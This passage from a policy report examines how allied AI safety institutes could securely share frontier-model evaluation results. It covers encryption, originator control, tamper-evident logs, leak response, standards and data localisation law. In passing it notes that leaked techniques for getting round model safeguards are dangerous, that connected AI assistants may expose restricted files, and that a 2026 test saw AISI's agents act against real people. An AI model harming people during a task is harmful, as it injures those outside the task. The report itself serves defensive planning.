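A system for sharing evaluation results needs to keep them secret, prevent forgery and tampering, and deliver them when they are needed. Security engineers call these goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker who can forge messages could send ten governments a false warning about a company's new model, or withdraw a true one. An attacker who can knock the server offline just before a model's launch could stop a warning from arriving.

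In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) estimate how dangerous it is to let outsiders handle evaluation results. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they rated most combinations of access type and harm type as low, medium or high risk. Access to evaluation data and results is a high risk for accidental exposure, a medium risk for helping someone get round a model's safeguards, and a low risk for real-world attacks. Overall it is among the least dangerous kinds of access, while the ability to change the model itself is the most dangerous.

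Those ratings concern outside evaluators working under agreements with developers. An exchange could hold results on several companies' unreleased models in one place, so a thief might learn from a single break-in where each model is weakest.

Test results can also leak by word of mouth. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are impossible to memorise, but a finding such as "the new model takes over hospital networks" is easy to remember and repeat. The techniques behind AI progress can leak in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect them. The experts consulted for the study worried most about people, including employees who let things slip in casual conversation or at conferences.

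The study, from the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes. The last column applies them to an exchange.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Who might attack an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who finds an unprotected inbox |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker looking for anything to sell |
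| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A criminal gang, industrial spies, a disgruntled official |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | A foreign intelligence service |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level that should usually stop it, though at level 5 RAND claims only a plausible defence. Level 3 includes formal labels for sensitive material, a programme to detect insider threats, and a ban on personal devices for sensitive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ordinary companies can probably meet level 3. Level 4 adds networks with no outside connection, strict travel rules, and screening of staff as they leave secure rooms. These additions would change how an institute works.

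Level 3 seems a realistic aim for most of what an exchange would carry. But the most capable states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, and early warning of a rival's AI weaknesses could well justify one. Members should therefore assume that a determined intelligence service may read whatever they protect at level 3, and keep anything whose theft would be disastrous out of the exchange.

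### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key. Shared results need to be encrypted in transit between governments, at rest on members' disks and, where possible, while they are being processed. Protecting them during processing requires special hardware called a secure enclave, and matters most when members analyse results together.

The TAXII protocol encrypts only the connection to the server, which can normally read the messages, so a break-in there could expose everything. End-to-end encryption avoids this. If AISI wanted to alert three partners, its software would:

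1. create a random key for this one message and encrypt the message with it;
2. encrypt that key three times, once for each partner, using a public key that the partner has published;
3. sign the package, so that partners can check who sent it and that nobody has altered it;
4. send it through the server, which can deliver the package but not open it.

Each partner then uses its own private key to recover the message key and read the alert.

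A reasonable minimum rule would require AES-256, a widely used cipher, for both end-to-end encryption and stored copies. Private keys would stay inside tamper-resistant devices. At least two officers in each country should be able to open an urgent alert, because a lost key can badly delay a warning.

A central secretariat could hold every member's encryption keys and quickly restore access when a member loses one. It would also be the most attractive target in the system, and a court with jurisdiction over it might order it to hand over the keys. If members hold their own keys, an attacker has to breach each member separately. That seems better for a small exchange, because the sender keeps the original and can send it again if a recipient loses its key.

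Encryption tends to fail at the endpoints, because a recipient has to decrypt an alert to read it, and malware on the laptop or a photograph of the screen can then capture the text. Encryption also doesn't hide who is talking to whom. If AISI sends large files to nine governments a fortnight before a launch, an eavesdropper can guess that its testers found something. Regular dummy messages of the same size would make that guess harder.

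Quantum computers are a longer-term threat. A large enough machine could break the public-key methods that most systems still use to exchange keys and sign messages, though AES-256 should remain secure. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca, some material is at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the material must stay secret, y is the number of years until members finish switching to quantum-resistant methods, and z is the number of years until a capable machine exists.

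Suppose, with invented figures, that transcripts from a biology test must stay secret for 15 years, the switch to quantum-resistant encryption takes 4 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. The last transcripts sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 19, but spies who recorded them could read them in year 12, 7 years too early. A cyber warning that becomes public in three weeks would be safe from this attack, although its signature must still resist forgery on the day the warning arrives.

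A new exchange should use post-quantum cryptography from the start and combine it with an established method, so that an attacker has to break both. It should also be able to replace an algorithm quickly if someone finds a weakness. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies wrote together, already recommends quantum-resistant signatures for the data used to train AI models, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list post-quantum encryption only at level 4. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set targets of 2031 for moving organisations' most important systems to post-quantum cryptography and 2035 for the rest. Those dates allow time to replace old equipment, which a new exchange wouldn't have.

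### Access, and the sender's control over onward sharing

Encryption protects against outsiders, but members also need rules for their own staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards that other industries use with auditors: accounts that expire on a set date, access limited to what each person's role requires, and no single person in control of every step of a sensitive task.

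In the invented hospital test, a duty officer at a partner's cybersecurity agency would need the alert, and an evaluator checking the finding would need the scores and settings. Neither would need next month's biology results, even if their rank would normally entitle them to see such results. Access to the file would then expire, say, 30 days after launch unless somebody renewed it.

A minimum access rule could require every account to belong to a named person and to use a physical security key as well as a password. Access would expire automatically, and members would remove a departing employee's account the same day.

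These rules can fail through software that nobody thinks of as a user. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large volumes of data. An institute that connects an AI assistant to its files takes a similar risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that such an assistant may show restricted material to staff who aren't authorized to see it. The baseline should therefore treat each assistant as an account with its own narrow permissions.

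A sender also has to worry about what happens to a file after another government receives it. Under originator control, a rule intelligence services have long relied on, a recipient may not pass information on without the sender's consent. Without this rule, information shared with one partner may also reach that partner's other partners.

Originator control relies mainly on recipients' promise not to share material further without the originator's permission. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta had not restricted access to the underlying files. Software can block forwarding and printing, but it can't stop someone from repeating a one-sentence finding.

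The rule can also delay a warning. In winter, nine in the morning in Seoul is midnight in London, so a Korean official who wants to alert a power company may find nobody to ask for consent. The EU poses another problem because it is one member of the Network but represents 27 countries. If AISI sends an alert to the EU AI Office, Germany should receive it only if AISI's consent covers EU governments.

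American intelligence reports often avoid such delays with a "tear line". The text below the line is a less sensitive version that recipients may share more widely. An AI alert could include two sentences that the sender has already cleared for hospitals and utilities. The sender would have to answer requests to share anything else within, say, four hours. If the sender does not reply, that should count as a refusal for transcripts, but arguably as consent for a plain warning about an imminent danger.

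Originator control also lets a government quietly protect its own companies. It could share an embarrassing result with one ally and then refuse every request to pass it on. Members can't fully prevent this, but they can require the sender to record each refusal and the reason for it.

### Logs that partners can check

A log records who opened, copied or forwarded each file. Partners will trust the log only if the member that keeps it can't secretly change it.

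A hash chain makes rewriting visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The fingerprint of each log entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces. If an official alters entry 40 to hide a download, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change.

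The official could still recompute the whole chain. Each member would therefore send its latest fingerprint to the others every hour, and they would keep it, so a rewritten log would no longer match their copies. Members should also compare these copies, or a dishonest member could show one log to Canada and another to Japan. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger for tracking changes to AI data, and the same method would suit access records.

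Members may not want partners to read the whole log, since it shows which of their agencies were interested in what. A Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, solves part of this problem by letting a member prove that an entry belongs to the log without revealing the other entries. For a log of a million entries, the member reveals only that entry and about 20 fingerprints (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20). Staff names can appear as codes that the member decodes only for an investigation.

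At a minimum, the audit log should let a sender see which institutions opened its material, when, and whether they forwarded it. The log should also record failed logins and changes to permissions.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations that run AI systems to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. An exchange should require both. Logs also miss conversations and photographs, and a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

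Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list another way to trace leaks, the "canary trap", in which each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document. If the text becomes public, the differences identify the source. In a safety warning, the sender should vary only the wording or layout, because allies who compare copies with different figures may think their results conflict.

### Responding to a leak

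Sooner or later something will leak. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts on what the field most needs. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance, and prepared plans for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the team work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, as they disclose.

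The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, sets a useful pattern for notice periods. An organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An exchange should move faster at first, because attackers might use a leaked finding within days. The timetable below is illustrative.

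| Time since a member suspected a leak | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Freeze the accounts involved and preserve the logs | The affected member |
| 4 hours | Tell the sender of the material and the incident lead, even if details are missing | The affected member |
| 24 hours | Tell all members what kind of material leaked; warn the developer | The incident lead; the sender |
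| 72 hours | List the affected files and replace any stolen keys | The affected member and the lead |
| 30 days | Explain the cause and recommend changes | Reviewers from two other members |

Members should choose the lead in advance, with a deputy from another country who takes over if the leak happened in the lead's own government. Otherwise, members may spend the first day deciding who is in charge.

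Closing a compromised account stops further downloads but doesn't recover the files an attacker has already copied. The sender has to decide whether the leak worsens the danger those files describe. If a technique for getting round a model's safeguards leaks before launch, the developer may need to fix the model or delay the launch.

Other members should keep giving a suspended member plain warnings, by telephone if necessary, because it still has hospitals to protect. They should withhold evaluation scores and transcripts during the suspension.

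The most likely failure is that a member stays silent about a leak. OpenAI delayed its Medicare warning partly to finish investigating, and a government that has lost an ally's secrets will feel even more pressure to wait. If members lose access whenever they report a leak, they will report late or not at all. Suspension as a punishment makes more sense for a member that hides a leak or ignores the review than for one that reports promptly.

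### What existing standards cover

Members wouldn't have to write most of these rules from scratch. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls for information systems, from passwords to fire protection. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. NIST is preparing overlays for organisations that use or develop AI, with drafts through 2026 and 2027 and final versions in 2027 if resources allow (NIST, 2026).

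*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay for the most extreme case, an AI company defending itself against class 5 attackers. It calls for a network with no outside connections, shielded buildings and two people present in the most sensitive areas. Links between protected sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the traffic.

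| Source | What it offers an exchange | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Encryption, signatures, a protected ledger, access by sensitivity, secure deletion | Onward sharing between governments; deadlines for reporting leaks |
| ETSI | Checkable requirements for access, logging, incident plans and disposal | Notice periods; rules between states |
| NIST controls and overlays | A detailed catalogue that members can adapt | Final AI overlays; an agreed selection for allied test results |
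| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Levels matched to attackers; advice on people and conversation | A formal compliance standard; arrangements between governments |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Protection for the most sensitive sites | A level of cost and effort that small institutes could bear |
| Hurel and colleagues | Risks by type of access; measures for developers and outside evaluators | Government regulators; open models |

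ETSI's standard is the easiest to turn into an audit, because it separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do and has a companion document for assessing compliance. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. But the standard is an awkward fit for a government institute that tests other people's models, because ETSI wrote it mainly for those who build, run or supply data for AI systems. It also excludes academics who create and test systems only for research.

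The NIST catalogue is probably the best foundation, because the allied guidance refers to it and the draft for AI companies builds on it. Members could write a short overlay that adds originator control, shared logs and notice periods. A government that doesn't want to depend on an American catalogue could work from ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and show how its controls match those in the NIST catalogue.

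RAND introduced its security levels in a 2024 report on model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their version as a tool for analysis, not a set of rules, so members should use the attacker classes to decide how much protection they need and take the actual requirements from NIST or ETSI. RUSI's matrix is best used the same way because its ratings are indicative. Google supported the RUSI project, though the authors say the views are their own.

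### Trusting another government's compliance

A signed checklist is the easiest form of evidence that a member follows the baseline. It helps an honest institute find its own gaps, but gives partners little protection against one that is careless or overstates its security. An independent assessor can test the claims and issue a certificate. Inspectors from other members can go further, for example by asking for the log of a particular file or checking whether a former employee's account still works.

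Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes relied on a capable lead body, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties, and they worked less well when any one of these was weak. Mitch and colleagues then compared options for AI companies and concluded that mandatory government standards would give the most security at the highest cost to industry. A voluntary scheme costs less, but companies may not join if its rules are too strict.

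Governments would join an exchange voluntarily, and penalties would be its weakest element. Cutting off a member that mainly receives results could be a serious punishment. But most results on unreleased models would probably come from Britain and the United States, so cutting off either would hurt the other members more than the country itself. These two would therefore be the hardest to discipline, even though they would have the most to leak.

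Members can avoid some checking by accepting one another's security certificates, as more than 30 countries do under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Some of these countries issue certificates and are assessed by their peers, while others only accept them. Recognition generally covers only modest levels of assurance, and governments can make exceptions for national security.

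This would work well for the equipment in an exchange. If a French laboratory has certified an encryption device, Japan needn't repeat the work. But the certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and an institute can still use a certified device insecurely, for example by leaving the password where others can see it.

Treaties on classified information come closer to what an exchange needs because they cover institutions and people, and their usual terms provide much of the security baseline. Such a treaty typically matches the two countries' secrecy levels and requires equivalent protection. It limits access to cleared people who need the information, forbids release to a third country without the originator's consent (originator control), and requires notice of any loss. Many also let security officials visit each other's facilities.

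The treaties have gaps, though. Most are bilateral, and many test results will be commercially confidential without being classified. The treaties also depend on politics. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime history, South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence agreement with Japan, another member of the Network. It suspended that decision in November but did not fully restore the agreement until March 2023.

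A workable system would probably combine these methods. Members would accept existing product certificates and security clearances, and pay independent assessors to check institutes that hold sensitive results. Inspectors from two other countries would visit every few years. Testers such as AISI and CAISI should undergo the same inspections as everyone else, since they would hold the most valuable material.

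### How the chance of a leak adds up

Take the invented 2% chance of a leak again, this time as each holder's independent risk over a year. If p is that chance and n the number of holders, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten holders, P = 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For three, it is about 6%. Over five years, P rises to about 64% for ten holders and 26% for three, if the file stays sensitive and the yearly risk doesn't change.

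Real holders' risks are neither equal nor independent. If nine members each have a 1% yearly risk and one has a 10% risk, the total is again about 18%. Halving the risk at the nine careful members lowers the total to 14%, while cutting the weak member's risk to 2% lowers it to about 10%. Helping the weakest member is therefore more effective in this example, and a common baseline is well suited to doing that.

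Shared equipment also changes the overall risk. If all ten members store the file on one server, and it can leak only from there, a 2% risk for the server means a 2% risk overall, rather than the 18% that ten independent 2% risks would produce. But if members keep separate copies and also use a common server with a 3% risk of its own, the total for ten holders rises to about 21%. A foreign intelligence service can attack every member in turn and needs only one success. A government counted as one holder may also have forwarded the file to 40 officials.

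The risk of a leak also depends on how long a finding must stay secret. A headline finding that becomes public in three weeks is worth stealing only until then. If each holder's 2% yearly risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance that at least one of ten holders leaks the finding in those three weeks is about 1.2%. That is lower than the chance of a leak if three holders keep it secret for a year. Attackers would probably try harder just before a launch, so the true figure may be higher, but the calculation still supports deleting sensitive files early and publishing findings once secrecy no longer helps.

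### One strict baseline or several tiers

Under a single strict baseline, a duty officer with an urgent finding wouldn't have to work out which partner may receive which version, and no member would be an obviously easier target. But if the standard were close to RAND's level 4, a small institute might need new buildings, separate networks and intrusive checks on its staff before it could receive any warnings. The countries least able to test models themselves would then be the first to lose access to other countries' results.

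The alternative is to match protection to the material, using the sensitivity tiers that members need anyway.

| Material | Minimum protection | How members prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings without the developer's name | About RAND level 2: encrypted devices, access by role, staff training, a duty officer | Signed declaration and spot checks |
| Scores, settings and developers' names before launch | About level 3: separate compartments, checks for insider threats, shared logs | Independent certificate and visits |
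| Cleaned transcripts and exact elicitation methods | About level 4, or reading only at the sender's site | Inspection and a treaty on classified information |

Leak risk estimates support tiered sharing, with plain findings going to more members than attack transcripts. Suppose three well-protected members each have a 2% yearly risk of a leak and seven less protected members each have a 10% risk. Sharing a finding with all ten over the three weeks before launch carries a leak risk of about 4.5%, compared with about 0.35% for the three alone. The relative increase is large, but a leak would expose only a short warning that doesn't name the company, a few weeks before it became public anyway, and seven more governments would have had time to prepare. The same increase would be hard to justify for a transcript that contains a working attack.

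Tiers could also leave some countries with very little information, because a cautious sender may mark everything as highly sensitive and leave the lower tier empty. Members could require every restricted report to come with a plain warning for the whole group, or a written reason why none is possible. Richer members could pay for assessments and equipment that help others move up a tier. A secure terminal and a trained duty officer cost far less than a testing institute, though some governments will hesitate to rely on a terminal that another country supplies and maintains.

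## Data localisation, digital sovereignty and the law on passing results abroad

Governments may object to a foreign-supplied terminal for quite different reasons. Some want their data to stay inside the country. Some would accept storage abroad as long as no foreign court or agency could demand the data. Others worry that the supplier's government could switch the terminal off. Politicians tend to call all these concerns digital sovereignty, but they need different remedies, and an exchange of test results doesn't raise them all equally.

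### Location, legal reach and dependence

An American company's data centre in Dublin keeps a customer's files in the EU, but a US court can still order the company to hand them over, and the US government could order it to stop serving Europeans. An encrypted file stored in Virginia has left Europe, but if only an office in Paris holds the key, an American court would get little from the storage company. A French-owned cloud may keep files in Europe and limit the reach of US law, but still run on American chips and software.

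A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, covers all three concerns. The European Commission presented it on 3 June 2026. It would make public bodies assess their risks before buying cloud services and then choose from four levels, which the Irish law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* (2026) sets out:

- Level 1 requires providers to keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that it doesn't have to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government.
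- Level 2 requires the staff who run the service to be in the EU too, with measures to block foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, with an exception for countries that the Commission approves.
- Level 4 removes that exception and requires European control over the software as well.

The Commission assumes that about 70% of public-sector workloads would need only level 1, which requires little more than local storage. It assumes that around a fifth would need level 2 and about 1% would need level 4.

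The proposal is still under negotiation, and the Council of the EU, where member governments sit, aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). Some foreign companies call it discriminatory, but Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it will probably preserve the status quo, because level 2 leaves room for "sovereign" services involving the big American providers and the assessment ignores hardware. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* notes that new European computing centres would still need advanced chips, most likely from American companies such as Nvidia.

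The proposal would affect where a French institute stores its evaluation results more than whether it may send them to London. The text, published by the Council of the EU, also calls for data to move freely between member states, so institutes in France and Germany could share one European data store.

### Which concerns apply to evaluation data

| Material | Must it stay in the country? | Does foreign legal reach matter? | Does dependence on foreign technology matter? |
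|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and plain findings | Rarely | Little, since many become public within weeks | Yes, if a foreign government could suspend the channel |
| Transcripts with personal data | Usually not, but EU law limits transfers | Yes, because they may describe real people | Less, since they are rarely urgent |
| Developers' trade secrets | Usually not, unless a contract requires it | Yes, because an order could reveal them to people the developer never approved | Less |
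| Classified findings | Usually, on approved systems | Yes | Yes |

Localisation laws tend to cover particular kinds of records. Australia, for example, bars the operators of its national electronic health record system from holding those records abroad. No Network member appears to have such a law for AI test results. A score such as "9 of 12 attempts" contains no personal data, so a government that wants to keep it in the country is usually protecting a secret and should handle the score as secret information.

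Transcripts are harder to classify in advance. The people in a simulated hospital network are invented, but AISI's agents acted against real people in 2026, and the transcript of that run could contain their names and messages. The same transcript might also include a developer's private prompt and an unpatched flaw in third-party software. The institute then has to follow the rules for personal data, trade secrets and security at once.

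### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national market regulators and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The AI Office would therefore have to justify keeping old transcripts in a shared library.

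The clause on sharing confidential information with foreign regulators probably doesn't cover AISI and CAISI. Under another clause, however, Article 78's duties of secrecy do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". That seems to leave the AI Office some room to send a plain warning to an allied institute. But the clause only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, and its drafters may have had cooperation inside the EU in mind, so the safest alert would contain no confidential information.

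The article also has a weak version of originator control. When police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk AI systems, an authority that receives confidential information must consult the authority that supplied it before making a disclosure that would endanger security, but doesn't need its consent. British testers used to stricter intelligence rules would probably want a separate agreement before sending the AI Office anything sensitive.

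Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice favours trade secrecy over scrutiny, and suggests giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. If that is right, how much officials share may depend less on the text of the article than on how nervous they are. An official hearing a company lawyer's concerns may hold back more than the law requires, especially at night when there is nobody to consult.

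An institute in an EU country that tests a model under a voluntary agreement may fall outside Article 78. Its agreement with the developer and its country's secrecy law would then limit what it could share abroad.

### Sending personal data out of the EU

Articles 44 to 49 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restrict transfers of personal data to other countries, as the law firm Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes. The AI Office follows a separate regulation for EU bodies with similar rules. A sender broadly has three options:

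- The Commission may have decided that the other country protects data adequately. It has done so for Britain.
- The two authorities may have a binding agreement with enforceable rights for the people concerned.
- An exception may apply, such as an important public interest. Regulators read these narrowly, so an exception suits one emergency better than a regular channel.

The United States is the difficult case. In July 2020, the EU's top court struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transfers to American companies. Bogdanov reports that the privacy group noyb was already pointing to possible shortcomings in its replacement. The replacement was also designed for companies that sign up, so a government agency such as CAISI could not rely on it. European institutes would need a binding agreement with CAISI before sending transcripts that identify anyone.

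Removing personal data can avoid most of the problem, since truly anonymous data falls outside the rules on transferring personal data, and an ally rarely needs names to study an attack. But automatic removal misses some details. If a set of transcripts contains 2,000 personal details and the software finds 99% of them, 20 remain, and a person has to look for those before the file is sent.

### American warrants for data held abroad

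In 2013, American investigators in a drug case got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft had stored them in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that the law behind the warrant didn't apply abroad. An appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, providers covered by the Act must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they keep it.

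A European institute that stores transcripts with an American cloud company could therefore lose control of them without anyone breaking in. But the Act concerns criminal investigations, and a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Curiosity about a French evaluation would not meet that standard, though an inquiry into leaked test results might. The statute also allows a subpoena or another kind of court order, with notice to the customer, for communications older than 180 days or files held only for storage and processing. An institute's cloud archive could well fall into either category.

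A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act provides a procedure for this, but only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on the courts' general respect for foreign law, which is less predictable.

European ownership doesn't always prevent such orders. Inside Privacy (2019) explains that if a European provider has an American subsidiary, investigators can serve an order on the subsidiary for any data it controls, possibly including data its parent company holds. Who can open the files matters more than the provider's nationality. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* notes that customers outside the United States can protect data by changing how their cloud is managed. For example, if members hold their own encryption keys, a provider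 can hand over only files that can't be read without those keys.

The US government is contesting European objections to the CLOUD Act. According to EconoTimes, citing Reuters, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats on 23 November 2026 to defend the law to foreign governments by 19 December, and wrote that it "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". The comparison with China is poor, since American courts supervise demands made under the Act. But a European institute still could not veto a demand, which may be reason enough to use another provider for a classified finding.

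### Export controls, secrecy and requests from the public

The American order of June 2026 restricted access to two models, not to test results. William Fry notes that the government never published the order's exact legal basis. Ordinary export controls can also cover technical information. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, covers some technology for software that breaks into computers, but exempts information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

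A transcript containing a working attack tool might reveal such technology, though a score does not. Reporting the flaw to the agency that will coordinate the repair fits the exemption well. Sending the whole attack to another institute for its testers to study fits less well, and an institute should get legal advice before running a test. Inviting the foreign testers to read the transcript in Washington wouldn't avoid the problem, because that could count as a "deemed export".

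Secrecy law applies to the individual official who sends the results. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, an official can commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure without authority, and the Act also covers confidential information supplied by another state. AISI's duty officer would need written permission in advance to send certain kinds of alert to certain partners. Without it, a sensible officer will wait for a senior colleague, so alerts will not go out at weekends.

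Freedom-of-information law, which lets the public request official documents, creates the opposite risk, because it can force a recipient to publish. British law exempts confidential information from another state, but officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it. EU institutions must refuse if release would harm international relations, without weighing the public interest. American law protects properly classified material and confidential business information, but has no general exemption for unclassified documents from allies. Parliaments can also demand documents, which is how the Australian emails about OpenAI's Medicare breach became public.

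Members therefore can't honestly promise one another complete secrecy, but they can promise to consult the sender before releasing anything, and can explain at the start which documents their law might force them to publish.

### Trade agreements

Most international rules against data localisation are in regional trade agreements, according to the OECD paper *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*. One such agreement is the CPTPP, whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. A member government may not require a company from another member country to locate its computers on the government's own territory as a condition of doing business there. It may depart from this rule for a legitimate public policy aim, if the measure isn't disguised protectionism and goes no further than necessary.

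The pact's chapter on electronic commerce excludes government procurement and information that a government holds or that someone else processes on its behalf. That description fits test results at a national institute almost exactly, so the chapter is less useful for an exchange than it sounds. The proposed EU cloud law also relates mainly to procurement, and its drafters rely on a public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

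Trade clauses may protect a private evaluator or cloud company that works across several countries, but they give AISI no right to receive an evaluation result from Japan. Members who want that right would have to write it into the exchange's own terms.

### What the 2026 cut-offs support

The case for digital sovereignty grew stronger in June, when the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The European lawmaker Aura Salla then warned against relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. French president Emmanuel Macron called the decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). US firms also dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe, according to a study cited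 in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

The State Department told its diplomats to respond that a pause or a 30-day test is not a "kill switch" and that no "magic button" exists. But Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so a narrow order had a very wide effect.

The episode supports reducing dependence but gives little support to localisation. Storing German test results on a server in Berlin would not have restored access to either model. But if an exchange had run on a service covered by the same order, its members might have been unable to send warnings for 18 days. Either a backup channel run by a company in another country or a list of telephone numbers would protect against that, and neither requires members to keep their alerts in their own countries.

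Storing data locally lets the country's courts and inspectors reach the equipment, and a government that keeps its own copy can still read it if a foreign supplier withdraws. But a hacker can attack a server in Seoul over the internet as easily as one in Singapore, so location alone does little to prevent theft.

### Evidence on the costs of localisation

The most direct evidence on security comes from *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025), which assesses "hard" localisation, a ban on sending data abroad, against ISO 27002, an international list of security controls. Localising personal data would harm 13 of the list's 14 categories, according to the summary in *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024). For instance, a company with offices in Berlin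 and Tokyo normally has one team that looks for the same intruder in both sets of login records. If the records can't cross borders, a team in either office sees only half the attack. A ban also limits the use of foreign security firms, in a global market worth roughly $300 billion a year, and disrupts the sharing of threat information.

The count measures how many kinds of protection rely on moving data, not how many more break-ins happen under localisation or how serious the harm is in each category. It also concerns personal data, which scores don't contain. For an exchange, the lesson probably applies best to access logs and reports of attempted break-ins, because members will need to compare those quickly if someone attacks several institutes at once.

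The OECD paper on localisation measures also reports higher costs, more exposure to fraud and cyberattacks, and less resilience to shocks. It draws on businesses in electronic payments, cloud computing and air travel, which know the practical problems well but have a commercial interest in fewer rules.

The economic estimates are larger but less relevant to sharing evaluation results. The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, written with the World Trade Organization, estimates that full fragmentation, in which no country lets data out, could cut global GDP by 4.5%, while open rules with safeguards could raise it by 1.7%. Exports would fall by 8.5% under full fragmentation, according to Oxford Economics' *How to regulate cross-border data without creating barriers to growth*. ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025) reports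 that the OECD study modelled rules on data flows separately from rules on local storage, so 4.5% is not the cost of localisation. Oxford Economics also notes that targeted storage rules have very different effects from rules covering a whole economy. A rule covering only a few institutes' transcripts would have almost no effect on GDP in such a model.

Some governments hope that restricting data transfers will attract computing capacity to their countries. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tested this using data-centre openings in 158 countries. In most countries, limits on transfers of personal data had no effect on openings. In a group of "downstream" economies, rules as strict as the GDPR were followed by one-third more openings. There was no change for cryptocurrency data centres, which such laws don't affect, so it is more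 likely that the laws caused the increase. Localisation can attract investment in some places, but it is an unreliable way to gain independence.

None of this research measures how long an urgent warning would be delayed, which would depend mostly on who has to approve the transfer. If a legal officer must sign off each one and works only on weekdays, an alert that is ready at six on a Friday evening waits 63 hours, until nine on Monday. A standard alert that lawyers cleared months earlier can go at once, even in a country with strict rules on other transfers.

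### Where to keep the results

An exchange could use one central server, where each institute would upload its results and permitted partners could open them within minutes. This is the simplest design for a small institute, which would need little equipment of its own. But every upload leaves the sender's country, the host country's courts may be able to demand material from all ten members, and one break-in could expose all the stored results.

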